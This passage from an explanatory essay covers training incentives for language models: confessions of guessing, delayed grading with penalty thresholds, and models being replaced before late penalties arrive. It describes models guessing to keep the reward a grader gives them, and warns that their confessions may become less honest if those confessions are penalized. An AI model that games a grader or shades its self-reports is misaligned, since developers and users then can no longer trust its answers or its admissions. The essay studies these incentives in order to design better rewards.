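Confessions alone don't discourage guessing, because the model keeps whatever reward the guess earned and gets more for admitting it. They are still useful, because a company can warn the user, or discard the answer and ask again. The developer could also use them to find errors its grader misses and improve the grader. But if it used each confession to penalize the answer being confessed to, the confessions would probably become less honest.

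### When waiting is worth it

Waiting helps when a later check would catch many more errors than an immediate one. Suppose a grader can spot 25% of wrong answers today and 90% in six months. To set a confidence threshold of 75%, the penalty must be 15 points if applied today, but only about 3.4 if applied in six months. With the smaller penalty, answering also remains worthwhile until the grader wrongly rejects more than one in five right answers, compared with one in 16 under the larger penalty.

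Medical advice, business forecasts and code that fails only under unusual conditions could all meet this test. An arithmetic problem doesn't, because a program can check the answer immediately and checking again six months later would reveal nothing new.

During those six months, the developer either trains without the delayed answers or rewards them provisionally and risks reinforcing errors. The model also changes. A question it couldn't answer in January may be easy by July, so a penalty based on its old answer may teach it to abstain when it no longer should. Wei and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their list of questions that a model couldn't answer went out of date during training.

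The model may even be gone by then. Artificial Analysis published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A four-year delay, like the one for British bankers, would span many generations of models. A clawback meant for a person would fail in this situation, because fining a trader's replacement doesn't deter the trader. Replacement matters less with models, because the developer can add the corrected answers to the successor's training data. The successor then learns from errors it didn't make, although users of the old model have already suffered the consequences.
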